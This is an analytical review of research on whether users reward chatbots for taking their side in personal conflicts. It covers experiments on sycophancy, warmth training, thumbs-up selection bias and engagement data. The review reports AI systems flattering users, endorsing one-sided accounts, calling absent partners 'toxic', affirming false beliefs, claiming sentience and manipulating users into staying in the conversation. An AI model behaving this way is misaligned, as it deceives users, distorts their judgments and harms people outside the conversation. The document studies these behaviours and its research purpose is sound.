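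People chose the sycophantic AI 54.6% of the time, compared with the 33.3% expected if they had no preference. The result did not depend on the topic or the order of the conversations. This is better evidence about preferences than ratings of a single reply, because people discussed their own lives and tried the alternatives before choosing.

The test statistic in the paper implies that the other two AIs received about 25% and 20% of the choices. If people choose among three options by the same rule that the Bradley-Terry model applies to two, they would choose the sycophantic AI over either of the others about 70% of the time when offered just those two, a difference in score of at least 0.8. This probably overstates its lead over the neutral AI, because people who picked the challenging AI evidently like some resistance, and most of them might take the neutral AI as their second choice.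 If all of them did, the sycophantic AI would lead by only 54.6% to 45.4%, a difference in score below 0.2.

Besides feeling understood, people who chose the sycophantic AI often found it easy to talk to. They were no more likely than other participants to say it gave the most useful advice. An earlier experiment in the same paper also found no difference in practical support between the sycophantic and neutral AIs. People who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

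The neutral AI's replies differed somewhat from reply B, however. Models lean towards agreement by default, so the researchers had a second model remove any remaining validating or affirming language from each neutral reply. In the dinner example, that could well have deleted "That sounds humiliating" along with any hint that the user was right. If so, the neutral AI offered less emotional validation as well as less agreement, and either could explain its loss.

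It is also unclear how much the sycophantic AI took users' sides. Participants could discuss any personal situation, including ones that involved no conflict with another person. A further experiment with 1,099 people did use conflicts, but the sycophantic AI did not lead users to blame the other person more than the neutral AI did. Perhaps it mostly supported the user and said little against anyone else. Or perhaps the neutral replies did not reduce the blame users already placed on the other person, as Cheng and colleagues' remark about implicit affirmation would suggest.

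### Going beyond the default

Naveed and Fain changed GPT-5.4-mini's instructions to make it more or less sycophantic. The ratings come from 200 people who discussed a four-day working week, a ban on single-use plastics and stricter moderation of social media. Each participant used one of four versions throughout: the default, an "objective" one, a mildly sycophantic one or a strongly sycophantic one.

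On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. The objective version scored 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the default, and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the default. After statistical adjustment, it scored 0.7 to 0.8 points lower than each of the other three versions on respect and roughly half a point or more lower on satisfaction. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures.

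Naveed and Fain confirmed the difference in sycophancy by running all four versions through the ELEPHANT test, which presents the same quarrel from each side. The default cleared both narrators of fault in 25% of the pairs, the mildly sycophantic version in 41% and the strongly sycophantic version in 63%. A model can therefore take the user's side much more often without users rating it any higher, at least when they are discussing public policy. However, with about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a modest increase in ratings. Its participants also discussed their opinions rather than a conflict with a partner or relative.

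The objective version's poor ratings are open to the same doubt as the neutral AI's. On ELEPHANT's social questions, it validated users in 50% of its replies, compared with 78% for the default, so it offered less reassurance as well as less agreement. Naveed and Fain say they cannot tell whether users objected to the disagreement or to how the model expressed it.

Yu and Rau's study, which tested five levels of reply, comes closest to comparing A, B and C directly. Trust in their study peaked at neutral or mildly supportive replies. If ratings follow the same curve, users in an experiment that compares only a partisan reply with a critical one could rate the partisan reply higher, even though they would have rated a milder reply above both.

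Yu and Rau's experiment also has a flaw, because the tone of the replies changed along with the verdict. The instructions called for a challenging tone in critical replies, an impersonal tone in neutral ones and mild warmth in affirmative ones, while sycophantic replies had to be "strongly approving, praising". Readers may have reacted against the praise rather than the side taken. The results are therefore little evidence of how people would respond to a reply like GPT-4o's ordinary defence of the expectant father, which takes his side without much flattery. Yu and Rau also did not ask people which reply they would choose. The fall in trust looked less severe in some relationship conflicts, so it might be smaller still for someone whose own relationship is in trouble.

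### Agreement passes for impartiality

On political topics, users mostly seem not to notice when a model is partial to them. If they did notice, they might discount its support. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 3,285 people talked to chatbots that either affirmed or questioned their views. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026), the first experiment covered gun control with GPT-4o, and the second covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare with GPT-5. The third used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers kept the numbers of Democrats and Republicans roughly balanced, so the results don't reflect the preferences of only one party.

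People consistently preferred the chatbots that agreed with them and considered those chatbots unbiased, but they considered the disagreeable ones highly biased. If users judge conversations about quarrels the same way, asking them to rate replies for fairness would not correct the problem, because they would rate the partisan reply as fair too.

The evidence from personal conflicts is more limited. Cheng and colleagues searched participants' written impressions for descriptions of the AI as objective or unbiased, and found them in 7% of comments on the endorsing model and 8% of comments on the disapproving one. Few people mentioned objectivity, so this doesn't show that users generally mistake endorsement for an impartial opinion. But endorsement didn't make the model seem less fair either, whereas Yu and Rau's readers, who had no stake in the outcome, readily saw that a sycophantic reply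 was meant to please. The results may differ because people find it harder to recognise bias in their own favour.

The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues separated two ways of taking a side. Some chatbots gave facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts drove the changes in people's attitudes, and validation drove their enjoyment. Validation here means affirming someone's political opinion, which is closer to endorsement than to sympathy, so the result doesn't show that people merely want comfort. It does suggest that when a user complains about their partner, ratings would reward "you're right" more than a one-sided list of the partner's faults, though the list could do more to harden the user's view of the partner.

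These preferences come from a comparison between agreement and opposition, as in the *Science* study. A chatbot instructed to question someone's beliefs about abortion is unlike one that listens and withholds judgment.

### What weight the experiments give to side-taking

The experiments clearly show that people prefer a model that supports them to one that opposes them. Cheng and colleagues found this with imagined and real conflicts, and Rathje and colleagues found it with political opinions. These results establish a positive b in the rating equation only for the change from blame to support. Even for that change, it is unclear how much of the effect in the first vignette experiment came from the friendly tone of the replies.

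The results conflict on the effect of moving from comfort to partisanship, the step that matters most to the absent party. Most participants chose the sycophantic AI in the three-way choice, which suggests that b is positive, but the neutral AI's comforting language had been removed, so c may explain part of the preference. Naveed and Fain's sycophantic versions did no better than the default, which suggests that b is near zero when a model is already agreeable. Yu and Rau's curve suggests that b is negative for readers with no stake in the quarrel, unless the praise explains the result.

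Ratings may rise steeply as a reply moves from reproach to mild support, then level off, and eventually fall when the support becomes flattery. This pattern fits most of these findings. It would also make a single number for b misleading, because the reward for a little more side-taking would depend on how much the reply already contained. For someone in the middle of their own quarrel, ratings might level off only at a higher level of support. The evidence doesn't support a best guess for b, since it is consistent with either a small positive value or zero at equal warmth.

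### The missing experiment

To settle whether users rate an answer higher because it takes their side, an experiment would show replies A, B and C to people who are in a conflict of their own. The replies would have the same sympathetic opening and length, and differ only in the verdict. Outsiders would first confirm that the replies were equally warm, because a verdict against the user can easily sound cold, as Cheng and colleagues' impersonal critic did.

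Some participants would rate a single reply, as people do with a thumbs-up, and others would choose between two. A separate group with no part in the quarrels would rate the same replies, to test whether a preference for A depends on being involved in the quarrel.

The researchers would also need the other person's account of at least some of the quarrels to distinguish users who reward unwarranted support from users who were in the right and recognised good advice. They would have to exclude conflicts involving violence or coercion, because nobody should randomly assign reply C to someone in danger.

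Such a study would need about 770 people per reply to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference between A and B, if ratings vary as much as they did in the live chat. That is nearly twice as many people as Cheng and colleagues had for each of their two models.

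## Whether the rating rewards agreement or feeling understood

The experiments on partisan replies don't show how much users liked the verdict and how much they liked the comfort that came with it. Psychologists have long studied comfort, mostly in conversations between people who know each other. Several recent AI studies have varied warmth and agreement separately, which allows a rough comparison of replies A and B.

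### What people want when they vent

Nils and Rimé (2012), in *Beyond the Myth of Venting*, review research in which people shared 80 to 95% of their emotional experiences with someone else, usually soon afterwards and often more than once. Asked why, most people say they want comfort, support and validation (socio-affective reasons), and few say they want help seeing the event differently (cognitive support). Shortly after something upsetting, people tend to stick to their first interpretation of it, and their listeners go along with this. The more intense the experience, the more listeners comfort the person and the less they discuss what happened.

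Research gives little support to the common belief that talking about a bad experience makes the feeling fade. In one comparison, experiences that people had shared still affected them as much as experiences they had kept secret. Yet people consistently say that talking about their emotions helped.

Reply B offers some of each kind of support. It comforts the user with "That sounds humiliating" and invites them to reconsider the evening by asking about the partner. Reply A's verdict against the partner is harder to classify. It isn't strictly comfort, but a humiliated person may well experience it as comfort, and "validation" in everyday speech covers both. So the finding that people want validation doesn't by itself favour reply B.

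Psychologists use the term perceived partner responsiveness for the sense that another person understands, values and cares about you. Nils and Rimé cite studies finding that listeners who express understanding and concern make people feel closer to them.

### Comforting listeners and reframing listeners

Nils and Rimé tested the two kinds of support directly. They asked 89 psychology students to each bring someone close to them, usually a friend. Each guest watched a nine-and-a-half-minute film about child prostitution, cruelty to livestock and the Nazi concentration camps, then talked about it with the student for five to ten minutes.

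The students were told to be either comforting or emotionally neutral. Half of each group also offered a more hopeful view of the film, for example that such footage had led to tougher laws against sex tourism. The other half gave no opinion. Two days later the guests watched the film again and said how much the conversation had benefited them. The table shows the average for each kind of listener.

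| Listener | Upset just after talking (1–10) | Upset after second viewing (1–10) | Closeness just after talking (1–7) | Perceived benefit (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comforting, with reframing | 6.50 | 6.09 | 6.43 | 4.62 |
| Comforting, no opinion | 7.55 | 7.15 | 6.50 | 4.47 |
| Neutral, with reframing | 5.82 | 5.30 | 6.05 | 4.23 |
| Neutral, no opinion | 6.65 | 7.02 | 5.86 | 3.70 |

Reframing the film reduced distress. After the second viewing, guests whose listener had reframed it rated how upset they were at 5.70 on average, compared with 7.08 for the rest. Comfort did not reduce distress, and just after the conversation the comforted guests were more upset than the others. But they felt closer to their listener and less lonely. They also reported more benefit from talking (4.51 compared with 3.96), though this difference fell short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

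The questions about benefit covered whether the conversation had made people feel better, given them a different perspective and reduced their negative feelings. Comforted guests tended to score the conversation higher, even though comfort had produced neither a new perspective nor fewer negative feelings. If users rate chatbots the same way, a thumbs-up partly reflects that the user felt cared for, whatever else the reply did.

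Two of these results favour reply B. Guests felt closest to a listener who comforted them and gave no opinion, so people can warm to someone who endorses nothing. Reframing did not spoil the comfort either, since guests who got both reported slightly more benefit than those who got comfort alone. However, no listener in the study behaved like reply A, so we can't tell whether agreement would have scored even higher. A hopeful fact about a documentary is also easier to accept than the suggestion that your partner may have had a reason for humiliating you. With about 20 guests in each group, only the larger differences are reliable.

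In other experiments, too, hearing a different view of an upsetting experience reduced people's distress. Nils and Rimé describe one in which people talked about an upsetting film to a listener who either supported or challenged their view of it. Only those with the challenging listener recovered better than people who had not talked. In *An Experimental Study on the Effectiveness of Disclosing Stressful Life Events*, messages that reinterpreted an event reduced negative emotions, particularly for people who had just expressed their deepest feelings about it. People who had already reinterpreted the event did not benefit from any kind of message.

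### Going over it again together

Comfort can also prolong a grievance when it becomes a habit. Psychologists call it co-rumination when friends frequently discuss problems and dwell on the bad feelings. Co-rumination predicts closer friendships but also depression, so people may value conversations that harm them. *Intra- and interpersonal emotion regulation and adjustment symptoms in couples* similarly distinguishes co-brooding, in which partners dwell on a problem together, from co-reappraisal, in which they change what the event means to them as they talk.

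Reply A makes it easy for the dinner user to keep going over the evening, because once the chatbot has called the partner selfish, the natural next message is another example of selfishness. Reply B's question could lead the user to reinterpret what happened, but they might also answer "nothing, they're just like that".

Chi and colleagues use co-rumination, in which friends ruminate together, as an analogy for what chatbots may do to people who vent. GPT-5.6's replies to venting posts scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on soothing than its replies to requests for advice, and 0.31 higher on endorsing. When it endorsed, it mostly agreed calmly with the user's account of why something happened or who had behaved badly, and seldom made the language more emotional. Chi and colleagues did not measure how such replies affect users, so the parallel remains a hypothesis.

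### Disagreement sounds like bad listening

The view that ratings reward feeling understood assumes that users can feel understood by someone who doesn't agree with them. Ren and Schaumberg (2024), in *Disagreement Gets Mistaken for Bad Listening*, cast doubt on this in 11 studies with 3,396 adults. They held a listener's behaviour constant or varied it deliberately. Speakers learned whether the listener agreed with them only after the conversation, so the disagreement couldn't have affected how well anyone had listened. Speakers still thought that listeners who disagreed had listened less well, whether they had talked by video or in a text chat. The effect remained when the researchers controlled for other good impressions of the listener.

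The psychologists quoted earlier insist that being understood is different from being told you are right, but speakers evidently don't always distinguish the two. When users say that a chatbot understood them, they may partly mean that it agreed. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants who used a neutral AI rated it 0.56 points lower than the people in their lives on how understood they felt. For those who used a sycophantic AI, the gap was only 0.13 points, though that AI may have been more comforting as well as more agreeable.

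The 11 studies had one exception. According to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, disagreeing listeners got credit for listening well when they expressed respect and interest and explained in general terms why they disagreed. But speakers took this to mean that the listener partly agreed. Ren and Schaumberg concluded that showing disagreement and attention at once may be "prohibitively difficult".

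Something similar seems to happen with chatbots. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, people rated chatbots with high or low sycophancy in personal and moral conversations. The low-sycophancy chatbots scored 3.04 for uncritical agreement in personal conversations and 2.39 in moral ones. So when people talk about their own lives, even a low-sycophancy chatbot can seem to agree with them, which fits the reason Cheng and colleagues gave for leaving out a neutral condition.

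This helps reply B's rating. Ren and Schaumberg tested listeners who disagreed, as reply C does. Reply B neither agrees nor disagrees, and a user who hears some agreement in it will probably feel listened to. But if that is why the user likes it, the high rating still rewards agreement that the user only imagined.

Saluk, Itzchakov and colleagues (2026), in *Listening across the divide*, report that good listening improves speakers' well-being in the moment, even during open disagreement, by satisfying basic psychological needs. A listener can therefore help someone they disagree with and still get less credit than one who agrees.

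### Kinder criticism

Several AI studies come closer to separating the weights b and c. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) kept each reply's verdict fixed and changed its wording. They collected replies that told a poster they were in the wrong, some written by r/AmITheAsshole users and some by models. A model then rewrote each reply in more receptive language, which acknowledges the other person's view, emphasises common ground and hedges its claims without giving up the disagreement.

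Two hundred participants each compared the original and rewritten replies to five posts. Rewriting raised the average quality rating of the Reddit users' replies by 1.50 points on a seven-point scale. Participants who thought the poster was in the wrong liked the rewrites at least as much as other participants did, so sympathy for the poster doesn't explain the result. Rewriting the models' own replies added only 0.13 points, probably because models are already much more receptive than people on Reddit.

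In the *Science* study's live chat, the endorsing model scored 0.46 points higher for quality than the disapproving one, also on a seven-point scale. If a critic is as blunt as a Reddit commenter, better wording could raise its rating by three times that much. But most chatbots already deliver criticism gently, and a gain of 0.13 points would close less than a third of the 0.46-point gap. The comparison is loose, because Isley and colleagues' participants were judging replies to strangers. Still, it suggests that developers can't make up for an unwelcome verdict just by asking current models to be a little kinder.

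Isley and colleagues also found that their rewrites scored higher on standard tests of social sycophancy, including three from ELEPHANT, even though 98% of the rewrites kept the original verdict. Training a model to lower those scores could end up removing the courtesy that makes criticism easier to take.

### Agreement with and without praise

In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot and varied its tone and agreement independently. The chatbot either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and it either praised the user or stayed neutral and professional. Since the chatbot never opposed the user, the experiment is closer to comparing reply A with reply B than to comparing A with C.

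When the chatbots used a neutral tone, people found the agreeing one more authentic than the balanced one, 4.09 compared with 3.71 on a seven-point scale. When the chatbots gave praise, people found the balanced one more authentic, 4.03 compared with 3.55. Sun and Wang's analysis suggests that people trusted a chatbot more when they found it more authentic. The agreeing chatbot also provoked less reactance, the irritation and resistance people feel when they think someone is pushing them.

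Users may therefore object to flattery more than to agreement, which fits the suspicion that Yu and Rau's readers were reacting to the praise. That would be bad for the absent party, because a model could side with the user in a calm, impartial tone without getting lower ratings. However, participants barely noticed the difference in praise, rating the complimentary chatbots 4.97 for how complimentary they were and the neutral ones 4.81. The reversal therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The topic was also self-driving cars, which few people care about as much as their own relationships.

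Chi and colleagues showed 94 adults a stranger's post about a personal matter, along with GPT-5.6's default reply and its replies as a friend and as a therapist. The friend and therapist replies both offered more comfort than the default, but only the friend replies endorsed the poster more. On a scale from 0 to 4, the friend replies averaged 2.87 for helpfulness and 2.93 for desirability, compared with 2.78 and 2.67 for the therapist replies. Neither difference was statistically significant.

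The study is weak evidence that comfort raises ratings and endorsement adds nothing. The share of replies that accepted the user's explanation of events was only 13 percentage points higher for the friend than for the therapist. If accepting it raised a reply's helpfulness rating by half a point, this difference would raise the friend's average by less than 0.07 points, which is too small to detect in a study of this size. Raters also overlooked 40% of the endorsements that two clinically trained experts had both identified. They could have rewarded endorsement without recognising it, but there is no sign of this in the data.

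People who bring their troubles to a chatbot differ in how much validation they want. In *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress* (2026), many participants valued confirmation even when the chatbot told them nothing new. One liked that it validated their feelings and also guided them when they were "reluctant to think about a solution". Another complained of "lots of validation" and would have preferred to be challenged.

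Validation can also fail by being too general. In two experiments with 82 participants, *MATE* (2025) found that GPT-4o's default replies felt hollow over several turns because they validated people in the same way whatever they disclosed. "That sounds humiliating" at least responds to what the user said about the dinner. A reply that opened with "Your feelings are valid" might lose to reply A simply because reply A is about the user's evening.

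### Warm models agree more

Even if users reward only warmth, models trained to be warm may start taking the user's side. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) collected real conversations between people and chatbots and had the chatbots' replies rewritten to be warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The training did not use user ratings.

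The researchers tested the models on factual questions about trivia, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On average, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the difference was 11 points. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says how sorry it is and agrees.

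When users expressed sadness, the gap in error rate between the warm models and the originals widened to 11.9 percentage points, but anger made no significant difference. Models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies did about as well as the originals or better, so extra training alone did not cause the loss of accuracy. Instructing models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025).

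*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) rejects the idea that empathy itself causes these declines. The researchers compared automatic measures of empathy with people's judgments, using pairs of answers with similar content. An earlier measure, apparently the one Ibrahim and colleagues used to track warmth, matched people's judgments less well than six alternatives did. This criticism of the measure is fair, but Ibrahim and colleagues also had people confirm that the trained models sounded warmer. The replies that Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote may also have differed from the originals in ways other than warmth, and one of those differences could have caused the errors.

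Isley and colleagues' work suggests that these results apply at least partly to side-taking, even though a quarrel, unlike a trivia question, usually has no correct answer. They gave models the same dispute twice, once as the user's own story and once in the third person, and scored how the verdict changed. A score of 0.5 means that the model was as likely to become stricter as more lenient when the story was the user's own. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.49. When instructed to be more receptive, the models scored 0.56 and 0.54. Claude's 0.56 means that lenient changes outnumbered strict ones by 12 in every 100 disputes.

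The shift largely disappeared when the model first wrote its answer and then revised only the wording. Claude scored 0.48 and Gemini 0.50, and both became considerably more receptive. So a model can be warm without giving in to the user, but it may need to decide on its answer before softening the wording. But a third-person version of the dinner would still contain only the user's side of the story, so a model could be unfair to the partner in both versions and still score 0.5.

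If training a model to be warmer also makes it more agreeable, the weights in the rating equation alone don't determine what it will learn. Even if users gave no credit for side-taking (b = 0), a developer who trained on their ratings might still get a more partisan model, because rewarding comfort had made it more agreeable. The therapist version of GPT-5.6 shows that warmth doesn't have to come with agreement.

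### Whether reply B can earn the same rating

Validation without endorsement can probably earn as high a rating as reply A from someone reading about another person's quarrel. Chi and colleagues' raters found the two styles about equally helpful, and Yu and Rau's readers trusted moderate support more than strong support. The result is less certain for the person who sat through the dinner. Comfort with no opinion was enough to make Nils and Rimé's guests feel close to their listener, but those guests had no one to blame for their evening. Balance irritated Sun and Wang's participants more than agreement did, even on a subject with little personal significance. Reply B's rating would probably come close to reply A's, though the evidence can't rule out a small lead for A.

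Much of this evidence comes from people judging other people, and agreement may matter more or less when they judge a chatbot. Users might tolerate disagreement better from a chatbot because it doesn't put a friendship at risk, as a friend's disagreement can seem to. But if users value a chatbot's sympathy less because it takes less time and effort than a friend's, their ratings could depend more on how it judges the partner. Sun and Wang also point out that a text conversation has no facial expressions or tone of voice, so users may pay more attention to whether the chatbot praises them or agrees.

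The user's emotion probably also matters. Someone who is sad about the dinner may mainly want comfort, which reply B provides. Anger usually includes a belief that somebody did something wrong, so it is harder to validate the anger without endorsing that belief. "It's no wonder you're furious" implies more strongly than "it's no wonder you're hurt" that the partner is to blame. An angry user might also take the question about the partner's reasons as the start of a defence.

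On this reasoning, reply A's advantage should be greatest among angry users. Ibrahim and colleagues found the opposite in models, which deferred more to sad users than to angry ones. But they added the anger to factual questions, where the model had nobody to condemn. None of these experiments compared how sad and angry people rate replies about their own quarrels. A study that did would need to have angry users rate a version of reply B with the question moved to a later message. Nils and Rimé recommend a similar order, with comfort soon after the event and reframing once the person is ready.

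## What thumbs and engagement data from real use show

In the experiments, researchers asked every participant for a rating, but users of a real chatbot rate a reply only if they choose to, sometimes in the middle of a quarrel. The company also records how long every user keeps talking. These ratings and usage records are closer to what developers train on than the experimental ratings are, but they are harder to interpret.

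Real users often get replies that take their side. Anthropic used a model to check about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of them, but in 25% of those about relationships. One common pattern was that Claude agreed outright that the other person was in the wrong, based only on the user's account.

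### Verdicts on people outside the conversation

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on whether users like such conversations. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025, and a separate set that users had rated. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation will lead someone to form false beliefs (reality distortion), make value judgments that aren't their own (value judgment distortion), or act against their values (action distortion).

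All three occur in quarrels. In one group of severe value judgment cases, Claude called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "gaslighting" and told users to leave or block them. The users asked questions such as "am I wrong" and "did I handle it correctly" over anywhere from 15 to more than 200 exchanges, and consistently accepted the answers. In another group, which included disputes with neighbours, relatives and colleagues, Claude sometimes divided the blame in percentages. Across the moderate and severe value judgment cases, Claude most often judged a person's character, usually someone in the user's life.

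Reality distortion includes conspiracy theories and users' claims to be prophets, but it most often concerned what another person thought or felt. The distortion usually arose because Claude validated something the user already believed. Action distortion mostly involved Claude writing complete scripts, especially for personal relationships. Claude gave some users romantic messages to send word for word, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending them.

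Severe cases are rare. Anthropic estimates that they occur in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. But about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these three problems, compared with under 1% for software development.

Disempowerment potential only partly overlaps with side-taking. Replies A and C could both contribute to value judgment distortion because they give a verdict on the dinner, while reply B leaves the judgment to the user. A label such as "abusive" may also be accurate, but a classifier can't determine that from the user's account alone. Reality distortion is closer to side-taking because it typically involves validating an uncertain belief about someone else, but many conversations in that category aren't about a quarrel.

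### How users rated these conversations

The rated set contains 563,612 conversations from October 2024 to November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs-up and the rest a thumbs-down. Sharma and colleagues compared this baseline with the thumbs-up rates for conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential and for conversations in which users showed signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as regretting a message Claude had written for them.

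| Type of distortion | Example in a quarrel | Thumbs-up rate where there was potential | Thumbs-up rate where it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | Claude confirms a guess about a partner's motives | Above 79.8% | Above 79.8% |
| Value judgment | Claude declares a partner toxic | Above 79.8% | Well below 79.8% |
| Action | Claude scripts a break-up message | Above 79.8% | Well below 79.8% |

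Users gave more approval to conversations in which Claude validated their beliefs or judged other people for them, as the first camp would predict. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't merely a result of people rating relationship advice more generously than broken code. But the comparison doesn't account for warmth. Conversations in which Claude validates a user's suspicions are probably also comforting, and the second camp could attribute the extra thumbs-ups to that comfort.

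The low ratings in the last column result partly from how the researchers identified these cases. Their instructions to the classifier count an action as distorted only if the user connects their regret to Claude's influence, so someone who sent the break-up message and was glad they did would not count. Because the ratings come from users selected for being unhappy, they don't show that users in general punish bad advice once they have acted on it. They do show that users can express regret with a thumbs-down if they feel it soon enough. The value judgment result may also rest on very few conversations, because Sharma and colleagues found no such case among the 1.5 million in their main sample.

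The signs of reality distortion, by contrast, include remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which a grateful user would make. High ratings are unsurprising there too, but they show a weakness of user ratings. If Claude wrongly convinces the dinner user that their partner left to punish them, the user has no reason to give Claude a low rating for it, because they now think it's true.

The timing of the ratings could also explain part of the difference. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from 72.8% in December 2024 to 83.7% in October 2025, and disempowerment potential became more common over the same period. Conversations with disempowerment potential therefore come disproportionately from months when ratings were higher overall. The average rate from June 2025 onwards was about 82.9%, so if all of these conversations dated from then, timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate about three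 points above the baseline. Sharma and colleagues describe checking for differences between topics but not between months.

Another of their findings has the same problem. In months when personal relationships made up more of the rated conversations, disempowerment potential within those conversations was also higher, with a correlation of 0.83. But both figures rose over the period, and any two rising trends will correlate, so this may not mean that users are drawn to such conversations.

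Users also influence which conversations the classifier selects. Value judgment distortion reaches the moderate level when a user regularly asks the model to judge right and wrong. People who dislike its verdicts will probably stop asking, so those who keep asking are likely to be fairly satisfied. Users rated whole conversations rather than single replies, and nobody knows what they would have thought of a more balanced answer to the same message.

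Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations. Over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so a conversation that a person considered mild could still count as moderate. All the data comes from conversations with Claude, and users of other chatbots may want different things. Thumbs ratings may also overstate how much training pushes models towards disempowering replies, since a preference model that Sharma and colleagues tested did not strongly favour them.

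### Who clicks

Ratings depend on who bothers to give them. Suppose a company gives 1,000 users candid replies about their quarrels, and 700 are satisfied and 300 are annoyed. If 2% of the satisfied users and 6% of the annoyed ones leave a rating that matches their reaction, the company receives 14 thumbs-ups and 18 thumbs-downs. Only 44% of its ratings are positive, although 70% of the users are satisfied.

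The company could still compare different kinds of reply if this happened equally with all of them, but people who dislike a partisan reply may react less strongly than people who have just been told they were wrong. Suppose another 1,000 users receive partisan replies, and again 700 are satisfied and 300 are not, but this time both groups click 2% of the time. The company receives 14 thumbs-ups and 6 thumbs-downs, so 70% of the ratings are positive. The partisan replies appear far better, even though users are equally satisfied with both kinds. Randomly assigning users to the two kinds of reply would not solve this, because the users who click would still differ.

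The click rates in this example are invented, but large distortions seem to occur. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system with 34% positive feedback and an estimated true satisfaction rate of 83%. Both figures can be right only if dissatisfied users were about nine times as likely to click as satisfied ones. The 83% comes from a statistical correction, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

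Claude's ratings are very different, with about four thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down. If its users clicked at the rates in the example, about 92% of them would have to be satisfied to produce that ratio. Alternatively, Claude's satisfied users may click more readily than those in the example. Anthropic suspects that its feedback over-represents both very good and very bad conversations. Clicking also shares the full conversation with the company, which might discourage someone who has just described their marriage in detail. If so, the ratings would under-represent the most personal quarrels.

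A company can't work out the bias from the clicks alone. The 14 thumbs-ups and 18 thumbs-downs could equally come from 500 satisfied users who click 2.8% of the time and 500 annoyed users who click 3.6% of the time. Morandi and Viswanathan had this problem when they simulated biased feedback on a public dataset. Versions of their correction that started with little information about clicking habits missed the true satisfaction rate by 22 to 33 percentage points. With rough prior estimates of how often people click and how far thumbs-downs outnumber thumbs-ups, the error was 4 to 13 points.

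The method groups conversations by topic and gives each topic its proper weight. This would help if people rated relationship advice more often than recipes. It would help less with side-taking, because candid and partisan replies to similar quarrels would probably fall into the same group. To correct for that, a company would have to ask a random sample of users whether they were satisfied, including people who would never have clicked a rating.

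### Conversation length and return visits

Engagement metrics largely avoid this problem because they cover everyone who uses the product, but the same number can have opposite meanings. If the user in the dinner example exchanges 40 messages with a chatbot, they may feel comforted, be too upset to stop, or be arguing with it. If they leave after three messages, they may have given up in irritation or gone to call their partner. If they return the next evening, the advice could have worked, or it could have made the quarrel worse and left them needing more advice.

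Some of the heaviest users in Sharma and colleagues' data were clearly not doing well. In one group with severe dependence, people consulted Claude across 40 to more than 300 exchanges, even asking whether to shower or eat first. If conversation length were used to measure satisfaction, they would rank among the most satisfied users. Conversations full of verdicts on partners were also long, but this doesn't show that verdicts keep people talking, because a longer conversation gives a classifier more chances to find repeated requests for judgment.

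Among people with intense attachments to chatbots, emotional messages are associated with much longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analyses logs in which some users exchanged tens of thousands of messages over a few months. The researchers estimated how much of a conversation remained after each message, allowing for how far it had already gone. After either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was more than twice as long on average. Conversations also tended to continue for longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. The direction of cause is unclear, because a lonely or infatuated user might have kept writing whatever the chatbot said.

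Companion apps are chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner, and some put emotional pressure on users who try to leave, with messages such as "I exist solely for you". *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes an experiment on whether these messages keep people talking, and whether any effect comes from curiosity, guilt, anger or enjoyment. This matters because longer use suggests satisfaction only if people are enjoying themselves. The researchers note that angry users might write more to complain or correct the chatbot, though they expect this to be short-lived.

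The same could happen in a quarrel. A user who receives reply C might send five indignant messages defending their conduct. All five would count in the reply's favour on a measure of conversation length, while a thumbs-down would count the same irritation against it. Engagement metrics therefore don't necessarily favour taking the user's side, and in a single conversation they could favour provoking the user. Over several weeks, a model that takes the user's side might do better if irritated users stopped coming back to the other one.

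Companies usually study these effects with A/B tests, which give different versions of a model to random groups of users. OpenAI ran such tests before releasing the GPT-4o update it later withdrew. Nie and colleagues used them to test eight new versions of Meta's AI characters after the public launch. Seven increased engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Over the whole project, the share of replies with positive sentiment rose from about 45% to 60%, and the share with a preachy tone fell from about 25% to under 18%.

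A character that lectures users less may also be less willing to tell them they were wrong, but Nie and colleagues do not report how often their characters took the user's side. What the characters said about people's lives also cannot explain all of the growth in engagement, because letting the characters generate pictures on request raised breadth by 1.7% in a separate test.

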